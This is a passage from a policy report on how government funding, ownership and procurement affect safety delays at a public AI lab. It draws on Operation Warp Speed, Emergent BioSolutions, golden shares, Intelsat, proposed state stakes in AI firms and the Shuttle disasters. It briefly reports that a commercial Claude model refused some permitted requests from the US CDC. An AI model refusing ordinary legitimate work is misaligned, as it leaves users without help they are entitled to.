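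- Companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials instead of after them.
- They overlapped the phases of the trials. One company took three weeks to review its mid-stage data before moving on, where it would normally have taken six months.
- They relied on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology, and carried out some animal studies alongside the human trials.

Manufacturing a vaccine before it is approved risks money. Suppose making the first doses takes six months and costs $1 billion, and the vaccine has a 60% chance of approval. A buyer who starts production during the trial wastes $400 million on average, but gets the vaccine six months sooner if it works. A company might refuse that bet, but it was cheap for a government whose economy had partly shut down.

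All six companies still tried their vaccines on a small number of people before starting large trials, but Warp Speed did shorten some steps. At least half of the companies began human trials before they had finished certain animal studies. One chose its dose without finding out whether a smaller one would work. Regulators also allowed the public to use the first two vaccines after about two months of safety monitoring, whereas a full licence generally requires at least six. The companies continued the trials, so some of the evidence arrived after public use had begun.

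### Paying for approval and paying for progress

Only Pfizer's Warp Speed contract paid solely for authorised vaccines, although supporters of the programme sometimes describe all its contracts that way. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) found that the other five companies could earn payments for reaching milestones, such as steps in production, whether or not the FDA had authorised their vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna are useful to compare because they used the same technology under very different contract terms.

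| | Pfizer | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money for development | None | $430 million in the first award |
| First order | 100 million doses at $19.50 | 100 million doses at $12.25 |
| Payment | After authorisation, as doses arrived | At milestones, without authorisation |
| Bonus | None reported | $3 a dose if authorised by 31 January 2021 |
| Access for federal officials to watch production | No | Yes |
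| Emergency authorisation | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |

Under Pfizer's contract, a delay would mainly have postponed payment. If delivery dates moved with authorisation, waiting a month for $1.95 billion at 5% interest would have cost Pfizer about $8 million, though it might also have lost later orders to a rival. Moderna got more of its money early, but it would have lost its whole $300 million bonus if it missed the January deadline. It would have missed that deadline if the FDA had insisted on six months of monitoring. The government had therefore given Moderna a financial interest in a shorter safety test, even though the bonus depended on a regulator's approval.

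The difference between the two companies' contracts does not seem to have mattered. Moderna won authorisation six weeks before the deadline, both vaccines were about 95% effective in trials, and both companies had monitored most of their volunteers for about the same time. The most likely explanation is that both had to satisfy the same regulator, whatever their contracts rewarded. Both also hoped to sell vaccines worldwide for years, so they had reason to avoid a scandal.

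Milestone payments kept smaller companies solvent and gave federal officials access to their factories, which Pfizer did not have to allow. They may also have made delays easier for companies to bear. AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for almost seven weeks in autumn 2020 after a volunteer in Britain fell ill, and Janssen paused its trial for 11 days. Neither company abandoned its vaccine or went ahead before the safety question was answered. AstraZeneca's October contract allowed the government to end the agreement if the FDA held up its trials for too long, but the government would still have paid the company for the work it had done.

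### The FDA's two-month rule

The hardest test of the system came in the two months before the presidential election of 3 November 2020. The FDA wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months or more after the last dose before asking for emergency authorisation.

Krause and Gruber (2020), both vaccine officials at the FDA, explained the reasoning for two months of follow-up in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful effects that a vaccine could plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. It is also long enough to see whether protection fades almost immediately. They accepted that the new technology in some of the vaccines was a reason to wait longer, but thought the pandemic justified the shorter period. The WHO had proposed three months, but they called two months the shortest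 follow-up that would give some confidence in the protection.

The rule made authorisation before the election very unlikely. For a vaccine with two doses three weeks apart, half of the volunteers would have needed their first injection by about 13 August, even if the FDA had decided immediately. The two leading trials had started only on 27 July. The FDA also wanted at least five severe Covid cases in the placebo group, KUNC (2020) reported, to tell whether the vaccine prevented serious illness.

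President Trump had said he wanted a vaccine "before a special date". When a reporter asked about the stricter standard in September, he said the White House "may or may not approve it", according to Endpoints News' *'Extremely political'*. The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, later told a House inquiry that he had fully supported his scientists' guidance, as Stars and Stripes (2022) reported. The inquiry described a wider White House campaign to influence the agency. Two officials told NPR at the time that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had been under review.

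The FDA got round the delay by publishing its advice on 6 October in an appendix to the papers for a meeting of its outside advisers. The guidance itself appeared hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). That night Trump called the new rules "just another political hit job", Roll Call reported. But the standard was now public, and a company that ignored it would have had trouble persuading people to take its vaccine. Nine vaccine developers had already promised in September not to apply until large trials supported their vaccines.

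The rule had little legal force. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) states on every page that its recommendations are nonbinding. The FDA was also not fully independent of the buyers, because it belongs to the health department, which was one of them. It resisted the pressure thanks to scientists with a reputation to protect, a committee that met in public, and companies that wanted its endorsement. It might have given in under a more compliant commissioner. Pressure was not limited to one party. House Republicans later alleged that the Biden administration had pushed officials to hurry the vaccine for children, as Fox News reported.

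### Emergent: paid whether or not it produced

Emergent BioSolutions shows what can go wrong when a supplier loses nothing by delay. In May 2020 the government gave the company a $628 million contract, mostly to reserve factory space for Covid vaccines. The government owed Emergent about $27 million a month even if the company produced nothing, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). The company's finance chief told investors that reserving the space involved minimal costs.

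Officials had plenty of warning. A federal audit in April 2020 found failures in quality control at Emergent's Baltimore plant, and in June the FDA told the company that the plant was not ready for commercial production. Emergent's head of manufacturing agreed in private, writing that "room to improve is a huge understatement". Production began in July anyway. The plant was making two vaccines, one for AstraZeneca and one for Johnson & Johnson, Janssen's parent company. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that a batch of its vaccine contained traces of AstraZeneca's.

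The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) found that employees removed tags marking suspect containers about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, and put them back that evening. The government had paid $330 million by the time it ended the contract in November 2021. The subcommittee's *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the count of wasted doses to 525 million, including 60 million that had expired in quarantine. No contaminated doses reached the public. Democratic staff wrote both reports, and Emergent disputed an earlier figure of 400 million, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

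Emergent's case is weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that steady payments make a lab careful. Emergent could have stopped for months to clean its plant and train its staff without losing any of the monthly fee, but it was also paid for the batches it made. Johnson & Johnson had agreed to pay at least $2.5 million a batch, and AstraZeneca paid for batches too, including more than $21 million for 18 that failed. These contracts gave Emergent a reason to start production before the plant was ready. The plant's quality control had also been poor for several years, so the rush exposed the problem more than it caused it.

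The government's contract required Emergent to keep the plant ready to manufacture to federal standards. Inspectors reported that the plant was not ready, but the government kept paying until the contamination came to light. Steady payments remove one reason to hurry, but a supplier that gets them regardless of quality has little financial reason to do the job well. The government may also have been too close to Emergent. Robert Kadlec, whose office awarded the contract, had earlier earned at least $360,000 as a consultant to the company. He told the inquiry that nobody had informed him of the inspectors' findings.

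### Does protection from lawsuits make suppliers careless?

In theory, a supplier that does not pay for injuries has less reason to prevent them. In the delay model above, a lab that bore none of the harm would release at once unless an approval rule stopped it. However, direct evidence is scarce, and these five episodes do not fit the theory neatly. Cutter had no protection from liability and caused the worst disaster, whereas Pfizer and Moderna had almost complete protection, because American law lets people sue the makers of emergency vaccines only for wilful misconduct, and their vaccines have a good safety record.

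One reason may be that Cutter did not expect to pay. A jury later decided that the company had not been negligent but had to compensate the victims anyway, which surprised the industry. A liability rule cannot make a manufacturer more careful if nobody knows about it until after the accident. The other reason is that regulators checked the later vaccines much more closely, partly because of the Cutter accident.

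Without protection from liability, there may be no supplier, as in 1976. The law Congress passed that year was a sensible compromise, because it moved the cost of unforeseeable injuries to the government but left manufacturers liable for negligence. *The Swine Flu Program*, a GAO report on the same episode, suggested considering full federal liability if the government continued to test every batch. This makes some sense, because whoever controls the tests can best prevent the harm.

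Protection from lawsuits can also leave injured people with very little. Under the American scheme for emergency vaccines, people apply for compensation instead of suing. By June 2024 the scheme had paid 51 claims, totalling about $6.5 million, according to ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID*. Only about $419,000 of that was for Covid vaccines and treatments. Most of the rest went to people harmed by the 2009 flu vaccine.

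A public AI lab would probably ask for similar protection, since no insurer could cover an accident costing $50 billion. The 1976 compromise would work less well for it, because if a government owns the lab and sues it for negligence, the money only moves from one public account to another. A penalty would have to fall on the managers, perhaps through their pay or jobs, to make much difference.

### What changes when the product is an AI model

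Operation Warp Speed worked because the FDA, an existing regulator, could refuse to approve a vaccine. A new body set up to approve AI models would lack the FDA's reputation, so it would find it harder to refuse a minister who wanted a model approved before an election.

Vaccine developers also filed their criteria for success with the FDA before seeing the trial results, which compared how many people fell ill in the vaccinated and placebo groups. An AI lab could copy part of this by publishing its safety tests and pass marks before it finishes training, so that nobody could quietly lower them as the release date approached. But AI labs have no equivalent of counting infections, and nobody knows how long a new model's dangers take to appear.

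An AI model is easier to recall than a vaccine, and in that respect safer, at least until the lab publishes the weights. Cutter withdrew its vaccine after 15 days but could not take back the doses that children had already received. A lab that keeps a model on its own computers can cut off every user within minutes.

The case for haste is usually weaker with AI. Covid was killing thousands of Americans a day by the end of 2020, so each month of extra monitoring would have led to many more deaths. A public lab's users could normally keep using an older model or someone else's while they waited for a new one. The two-month rule was a compromise for an emergency, and it would be a poor precedent for a lab that was merely behind its rivals.

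Governments could still borrow the idea of doing slow work in parallel. They could pay for secure data centres, outside testers and training for future users while the lab was still building its model, so that less of the project would have to wait for six months of safety tests. The gain would be smaller than with vaccines, because a finished model does not need months of manufacturing. But idle new data centres would put pressure on whoever had to approve the model, much as the polio vaccine waiting in warehouses did in 1955.

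## The state as shareholder

A government can buy part of a lab instead of ordering a model from it in advance. The lab then has no delivery date to meet and never has to repay the money. But the shares can give the state both a claim on the lab's profits and a say in its decisions, and these two rights create opposing incentives.

### Profit and control

A state with a claim on profits gains from dividends or from selling its shares for more than it paid, so it has a reason to want the lab to grow. A state with a right of control can vote on the lab's decisions or veto them, so it can order a delay for safety reasons.

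Ordinary shares usually carry both a claim on profits and a vote, but a government can hold one without the other. Non-voting shares give it only a claim on profits. A golden share is a single share, usually worth almost nothing, that lets a government veto certain decisions listed in the company's rules, no matter who owns the other shares. Britain made golden shares popular when it privatised state companies in the 1980s. It still holds them in Rolls-Royce and the arms maker BAE Systems, mainly to prevent foreign control of either company. In an AI lab, a golden share could let the government veto starting a large training run or releasing a new model.

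| | Claim on profits | Golden share |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment? | The lab gets its money when the state buys the shares | The share brings in almost nothing, so the lab needs another source |
| Who bears the cost of delay? | All the shareholders, including the state | The lab and its other owners |
| Who judges safety? | The lab's managers, unless the shares also carry votes | The government, or a body it appoints |
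| What follows if the lab fails? | The shares lose their value | Creditors may be able to sell the lab's models despite the veto |

The delay model shows how much the difference could matter. Left alone, the lab that loses $100 million for each month of delay tests for 3.1 months. A government that owns a fifth of it and thinks only of its investment wants exactly the same date, because it bears a fifth of the cost of waiting and a fifth of the lab's loss from an accident. A larger stake would not change this. The date changes only if the government can choose it and also cares about harm to the public:

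| What the government owns | Does it count harm to the public? | Wait it would choose |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the lab | No | 3.1 months |
| The whole lab | Yes | 12.7 months |
| A fifth of the lab | Yes | 21.3 months |
| A golden share only | Yes | No end |

A wait of 12.7 months minimizes the total cost to everyone, so the last two governments are too cautious. The government with only a golden share loses nothing by refusing forever, although in practice people who wanted the model would complain.

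Governments also use their vetoes for purposes other than safety. The American government obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. Three months later US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but dropped the plan when the commerce secretary made clear that the government would block it. A government with a golden share in an AI lab might want it to allow military uses, which were at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The share would be safer if it covered only decisions to train or release a model, because the government could then delay the lab's work but not speed it up.

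In Europe, a golden share would also have to satisfy the courts. From 2002 the European Court of Justice struck down several golden shares for deterring foreign investors, but it upheld the ones Belgium held in two gas companies. To use these shares, Belgian ministers had to object within a short deadline and give reasons they could defend in court. Such a deadline might be too short for a government waiting for six months of test results.

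### Launch aid for Airbus

European governments own shares in Airbus, and they have also taken a financial interest in particular aircraft through launch aid, the repayable loans mentioned earlier as part of the model for *Airbus for AI*. It works as follows:

1. A government lends Airbus part of the cost of developing an aircraft. A 1992 agreement with the United States limited this support to a third of the total.
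2. Airbus repays the loan through a levy on each aircraft it delivers.
3. If the aircraft sells badly, the government may never get all its money back. If it sells well, the government may go on collecting royalties after the loan is repaid.

Launch aid is legally a loan but works more like a share in the profits of one product. Britain lent £250 million for the A320 in 1984 and made a good return. It lent £530 million for the much larger A380, and Germany lent €942 million. Airbus said in 2006 that it would have to sell about 420 A380s to break even, but it delivered only 251 before production ended in 2021. It had repaid about a third of the German loan when it announced the end of production in 2019.

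The A380 was also late, mainly because its wiring did not fit, and the first one did not reach an airline until October 2007. The delay cost Airbus billions, but repayments of launch aid depended on deliveries, so they were postponed too. Similar terms would suit a lab that wanted to postpone a model. The lab would still lose sales, but it would be much less likely to default than if it had sold a revenue bond.

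If a model turned out to be too dangerous to release at all, the lab would owe little or nothing, and the finance ministry would lose its loan. Ministers who had approved the loan might prefer to hear that the danger was manageable. Airbus stopped making the A380 for lack of customers, not for safety reasons, so that case does not show how ministers would behave.

Launch aid can also lead other countries to impose tariffs. The World Trade Organization found that governments had charged Airbus less interest than a commercial lender would have, and in 2019 it allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. The WTO's subsidy rules cover goods, so it is unclear how far they would apply to a model that a lab sells as an online service.

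### Intelsat's owners were its customers

Intelsat built the first global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964. Members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they got satellite links, a return on their investment and access to the technology.

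Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed at least 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members still disagreed after 60 days. The United States could then win with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, which together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it for good. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

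Intelsat weakened its owners' profit motive by linking ownership to use. If a country accounted for a tenth of the traffic and owned a tenth of Intelsat, raising charges to bring in an extra $10 million a year would make it pay $1 million more as a customer and receive the same amount as an owner. It had no reason to push for higher profits, but it still wanted the satellites to work. In the early years, ownership matched use only roughly because shares relied on estimates.

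Most of the pressure to hurry was political. The American government wanted a quick victory in the space race, and it wanted satellites in service before new transatlantic cables could take their customers. It also wanted to reach poorer countries, and it gave up some speed to do so. MacAskill and Hadshar think the fastest way to an international system was probably to let the telephone company AT&T build one, but AT&T's design would have served mainly rich countries. The government instead chose satellites in a higher orbit, which needed simpler ground stations.

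A state that controls a project will sometimes accept slower progress in exchange for something it values, but it is less certain that it would do so for safety. Intelsat's members never had to weigh their own returns against a serious danger to outsiders, because a failed satellite mostly hurts its owners and their customers.

### Intelsat's rules applied to advanced AI

MacAskill has since turned this history into a proposal, with Hadshar's help as an editor. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for building artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The ownership would be as follows:

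| Owner | Share | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea | 15% in total | Yes |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% in total | Unclear |
| Later members, including companies | 23% in total | Only countries |

The United States could win most votes by itself. But deploying a model or publishing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Any four founders could therefore block either step, and so could the United States alone.

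Profits would be shared in proportion to investment, so the founders' financial stakes would be very uneven. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month, each month of delay would cost the United States $520 million and the other founders an average of about $19 million each. With less money at stake, the small founders could more easily be cautious, and their veto would give them much more power than their shareholdings alone.

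However, the draft treaty itself omits the requirement for six founders and asks only for two-thirds of the votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If non-voting shares made up 22% of the total and only the remaining 78% counted, the American 52% would be exactly two-thirds of the vote, and the United States could release a model over the objections of every other member. Non-voting shares would reach 22% if companies bought nearly all of the 23% set aside for later members. If the 10% reserved for cooperating countries also carried no votes, companies would need to buy only 12%.

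Besides votes, MacAskill proposes kill switches in the project's data centres, available to the leaders of every founding country. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model, if this proves technically possible. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they could also enforce a safety delay. Members would ban frontier training elsewhere and cut off AI trade with countries that refused to cooperate. If that worked, it would remove much of the pressure from rivals, which neither a golden share nor a patient owner can do. MacAskill thinks even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable.

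The financing would put more pressure on the project to produce quick results than the voting rules would. MacAskill wants training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The project would sell its shares in stages to pay for successive runs. Before each sale, it would have to convince new buyers that they would earn a return, most obviously by releasing an impressive new model. Unlike Intelsat's members, many of these buyers would be investors hoping to profit from other people's use of the system.

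### Do regulators go easy on public owners?

A state that owns a lab and also regulates it may be reluctant to punish it. The best evidence comes from American utilities. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, argue that the usual penalties work poorly on public bodies because taxpayers or customers pay the fines, and a regulator can hardly put a town's waterworks out of business. Managers who don't want to obey the rules can also ask politicians to intervene.

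They tested this with records of how public and private facilities complied with two federal laws, allowing for differences such as size.

| | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Clean Air Act | Safe Drinking Water Act |
| Sample | More than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, 2000–11 | More than 4,200 utilities, 2010–13 |
| Violations by public facilities, compared with private ones | 9% more likely to break the rules; 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation | 14% more health violations; 29% more likely to break monitoring rules |
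| Penalties for public violators, compared with private ones | 20% less likely to be fined | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

The differences in compliance are moderate, and the difference in formal enforcement against water utilities is tiny. Factors other than ownership may explain some of the gap. For example, a town may own its waterworks because no company wanted an old system with poor customers, and it is hard to control for that fully. Still, the results are in the same direction for two laws and three kinds of facility.

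Local governments owned most of the public facilities, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules, so the regulators had no profits to protect. If they were still more lenient with public bodies, a government that both owned and regulated an AI lab might be even more lenient. But regulators can be lenient with private companies too. The US Federal Aviation Administration owned no part of Boeing, yet it let the company do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

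Konisky and Teodoro's explanation also suggests that ordering a public lab to keep a model switched off would work better than fining it. The order would have the same force whoever owned the lab, as long as someone was willing to give it.

### Nuclear plants after they were sold

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) provides evidence that a stronger profit motive need not harm safety. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold almost half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged prices that regulators set to cover their costs, while most of the buyers sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to increase their profits.

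Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. This controls for lasting differences between the two groups and for industry-wide trends. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. None showed a clear deterioration after the sales, and some improved. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram (2012) estimated that the reactors' electricity output also rose by about 10%, mostly because shutdowns were fewer and shorter.

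The likely reason is that an unsafe reactor is also unprofitable. A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, selling at $40 per megawatt-hour, earns about $960,000 a day when it is running and nothing when it is shut. A company that sells at the market price loses that income whenever a fault stops the reactor, whereas a regulated utility could often pass the cost on to its customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this exception, in which doing one task well makes the other easier.

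Hausman's study of reactor sales is good evidence against the idea that profit always makes companies careless, but it is not really a test of public ownership. Most of the sellers were already private companies with shareholders, so the sales mainly changed how the reactors earned money. Many of the buyers also ran several plants, and their experience may explain some of the improvement. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that Hausman could study only the smaller faults that might lead to one.

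For an AI lab, the result probably applies more to breakdowns and everyday errors, which drive customers away, than to rare disasters. Delaying a release also differs from maintaining a reactor. Good maintenance kept income coming from reactors that were already running, while a lab that tests a finished model for six more months earns nothing from it in the meantime.

### Government stakes in AI companies

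In 2026, governments discussed or bought stakes in several AI companies. The completed deals were for small stakes in private companies, which do not turn those companies into public AI labs. Of the plans in the table, only Senator Bernie Sanders's would come close to creating a public lab.

| Company | State's share | Status | Votes or safety rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, a chip maker | 9.9% | Completed in August 2025 | No board seat; the government votes with the board in most cases |
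| OpenAI | 5% | Under discussion | None reported |
| Large American AI companies, under Sanders's bill | 50% | Proposed | Full voting rights and board seats |
| DeepSeek | 0.28% for a national AI fund; about 1.3% indirectly for China Mobile | Completed in 2026 | None reported |
| Moonshot | Size not reported | Completed in 2026 | None reported |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea of a government stake in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Under the version that became public in July 2026, each leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes the talks as "conceptual" and values OpenAI's 5% at more than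 $40 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether other companies would agree. In June, Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, had noted that there was no legal mechanism for such a deal, which would probably need an act of Congress. There is no sign that the talks have produced one.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out a conflict of interest: the government would own part of a company while deciding whether to limit that company's releases. The federal government already has some of this conflict because it takes 21% of companies' profits in tax, and a 5% stake would add a claim on only about 4% of pre-tax profits. But a company that makes no profit pays little tax, whereas its share price reacts to news immediately. If a postponed release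 cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the fund would lose about $4 billion, and the public would see the loss.

OpenAI may also want gentler treatment. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things, and an investor in both companies told Axios that the offer looked like a political move. The government had already slowed OpenAI down without owning shares. In June, the company delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

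Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is much larger and would give the state real control. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to issue enough new shares for a public fund to own half of each. A seven-member commission would vote those shares and choose directors. The president could dismiss commissioners only for misconduct or neglect. The directors could put public safety ahead of the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it. That would remove a serious obstacle to a safety delay. However, with half the votes, the fund could block a proposal but could not pass one if all the other shareholders objected.

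The same bill would give voters a reason to want AI companies to grow. The fund could pay out 5% of its average value each year. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would be more than $1,000 for every American. If a long delay lowered the companies' value by 10%, each person could lose about $100 a year. The fund could not bail out failing AI companies, which should at least discourage a soft budget constraint.

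Another clause would bar the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competing companies behave in the market. This is a sensible rule against price fixing, but it might also hinder safety by stopping the commission from asking two rivals to delay their models together. Companies often don't delay on their own because each fears the other. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, so the problem may never arise.

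In China, state investors have already bought shares in AI labs, but in the best-documented case their stake is very small. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan and kept control, although observers had expected a state chip fund to lead the round (Jiang, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). A national AI fund held about 0.28%, according to the company register (Eastmoney, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*, July 2026).

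Two state telecom companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, joined DeepSeek's second funding round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that they invested through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile provided about 7.7% of the partnership's money, which works out to roughly 1.3% of DeepSeek. The new shareholders of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, include state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai, according to Cheng's *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (2026).

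Even a small stake can give the Chinese state influence over a company. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a major subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of its three directors. None of the reports mentions a similar right to appoint a director at DeepSeek or Moonshot. The government hardly needs such a right to hold back a chatbot, because companies must register these services with the authorities before offering them to the public.

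## The government as main customer

A government can influence a lab as its biggest customer, even without owning shares in it. When a government agrees to buy a product that does not exist yet, the supplier mostly worries about delivering it, whereas a lab that already supplies a government worries more about keeping the contract.

### Depending on one buyer

A government contract usually lasts a few years. When it ends, the government can renew it, demand better terms or go to a rival. During the contract, the government may withhold part of the payment until the lab reaches a milestone, such as putting a new model into use at a ministry. Safety work that delays the milestone then also delays the payment. The government also influences what the lab works on. If four-fifths of a lab's income comes from a defence ministry, the lab will probably put the ministry's requests ahead of safety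 research that no customer has asked for.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters whether a lab has one customer or several. Suppose a lab can survive on half its income, and postponing a new model by six months raises the chance that a customer leaves at renewal from 10% to 30%. The table shows how likely the lab is to lose more than half its income.

| | No delay | Six-month delay |
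|---|---|---|
| One customer | 10% | 30% |
| Ten equal customers who decide separately | 0.01% | 5% |

The delay costs both labs the same share of their income on average, but it is far more likely to close the lab with one customer. That lab's director might therefore refuse a delay that the other lab would accept. Having ten ministries of the same government as customers would not give much protection, since a prime minister could tell all of them to stop buying.

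The lab's safety incentives also depend a lot on what the buyer wants. A health service that uses a model to summarise patients' records wants few mistakes, and may insist on tests that the lab would otherwise have skipped. A minister who has promised voters a new service by spring wants the model delivered by then. Other buyers mainly want the model to refuse fewer requests, sometimes for good reasons. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this.

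A government can want all these things at once. American defence officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and later tried to make it drop its limits on how they could use its model.

### The Space Shuttle's promises to its customers

NASA had promised that the Space Shuttle would make spaceflight "routine and economical". Much of the programme's cost was the same however often the Shuttle flew, so NASA could make each flight cheaper by flying more. In 1982 President Reagan made it the main launcher for military and civil government missions, and NASA also sold space on board to satellite companies. Under an early plan, the Shuttle would have flown every week. By 1985 NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990, but it managed only nine in 1985.

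The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that even nine flights had strained the system. NASA had received only about two-thirds of the spare parts it needed, partly because it had cut the budget for them, so technicians took 45 parts from other Shuttles to prepare Challenger for its last flight. Crews due to fly later in 1986 would have had too little time for their required simulator training, at a pace the astronaut Henry Hartsfield called "ridiculous". Flights also came so close together that engineers could not learn from one before approving the next. Managers held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit. That Shuttle's boosters came back with new damage to their seals, but the review was already over.

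Some customers asked NASA to postpone their satellites, and NASA generally agreed without charging the penalties in their contracts. But one such request changed the cargo on four flights, which took up the time of staff who were already behind. The pressure came more from NASA's commitment to fit everyone in, and its wish to prove that the Shuttle was no longer experimental, than from individual customers.

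Two science missions planned for May 1986 had to launch within a few weeks in May and June or wait about a year for the planets to return to the right position. This launch window worked like the contract deadline in the delay model. Both missions were to use Centaur, a booster whose volatile fuel worried NASA's safety panel. Officials had granted several safety waivers and left out improvements planned for the military version. After the Challenger accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to improve the two boosters.

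### The Challenger launch decision

The contractor Morton Thiokol made Challenger's solid rocket boosters. Rubber seals in the boosters' joints had let hot gas through on earlier flights. NASA's booster manager formally restricted launches because of this problem, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the seals had warmed to 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. A senior official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. The managers then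 recommended launching. Challenger broke apart the next morning, 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The customer, NASA, was also looking for a second supplier of boosters at the time. A lab whose main customer is a government would likewise have to decide how firmly to tell that customer that a product isn't ready. Rockwell, which built the Shuttle itself, had a similar problem on the morning of the launch. Its managers thought ice on the launch pad made the flight unsafe, but they told NASA that they could not assure it was safe to fly, and at least one NASA official did not take this as advice against launching.

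The two official investigations of the Challenger accident gave different weight to the customers' demands. The commission mostly blamed bad communication and management. It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch that day, and said only that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, notes that the commission's explanation has dominated later accounts.

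The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) blames the schedule much more directly. It found that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations", and that Congress and the White House had helped to create the pressure. It also disagreed that poor communication was the underlying problem, because managers at every level had known about the problem with the seals and failed to fix it. The finding is more believable because the committee oversaw NASA's programmes and had endorsed the Shuttle, so it was partly blaming itself.

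The House committee also criticised NASA's contracts for rewarding low cost and punctuality much more than safety. The contracts did include some penalty for failure. GAO reported that NASA considered cutting Thiokol's fee by $10 million after the accident, a small sum compared with the loss of a Shuttle and its crew.

### Columbia and the space station deadline

On 1 February 2003 a second Shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. By then the Shuttle no longer carried commercial satellites, and its most demanding customer was NASA's own International Space Station program. The program had gone billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress had made further support conditional on NASA showing it could keep to a plan. So NASA had promised to launch a key section of the station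 by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date.

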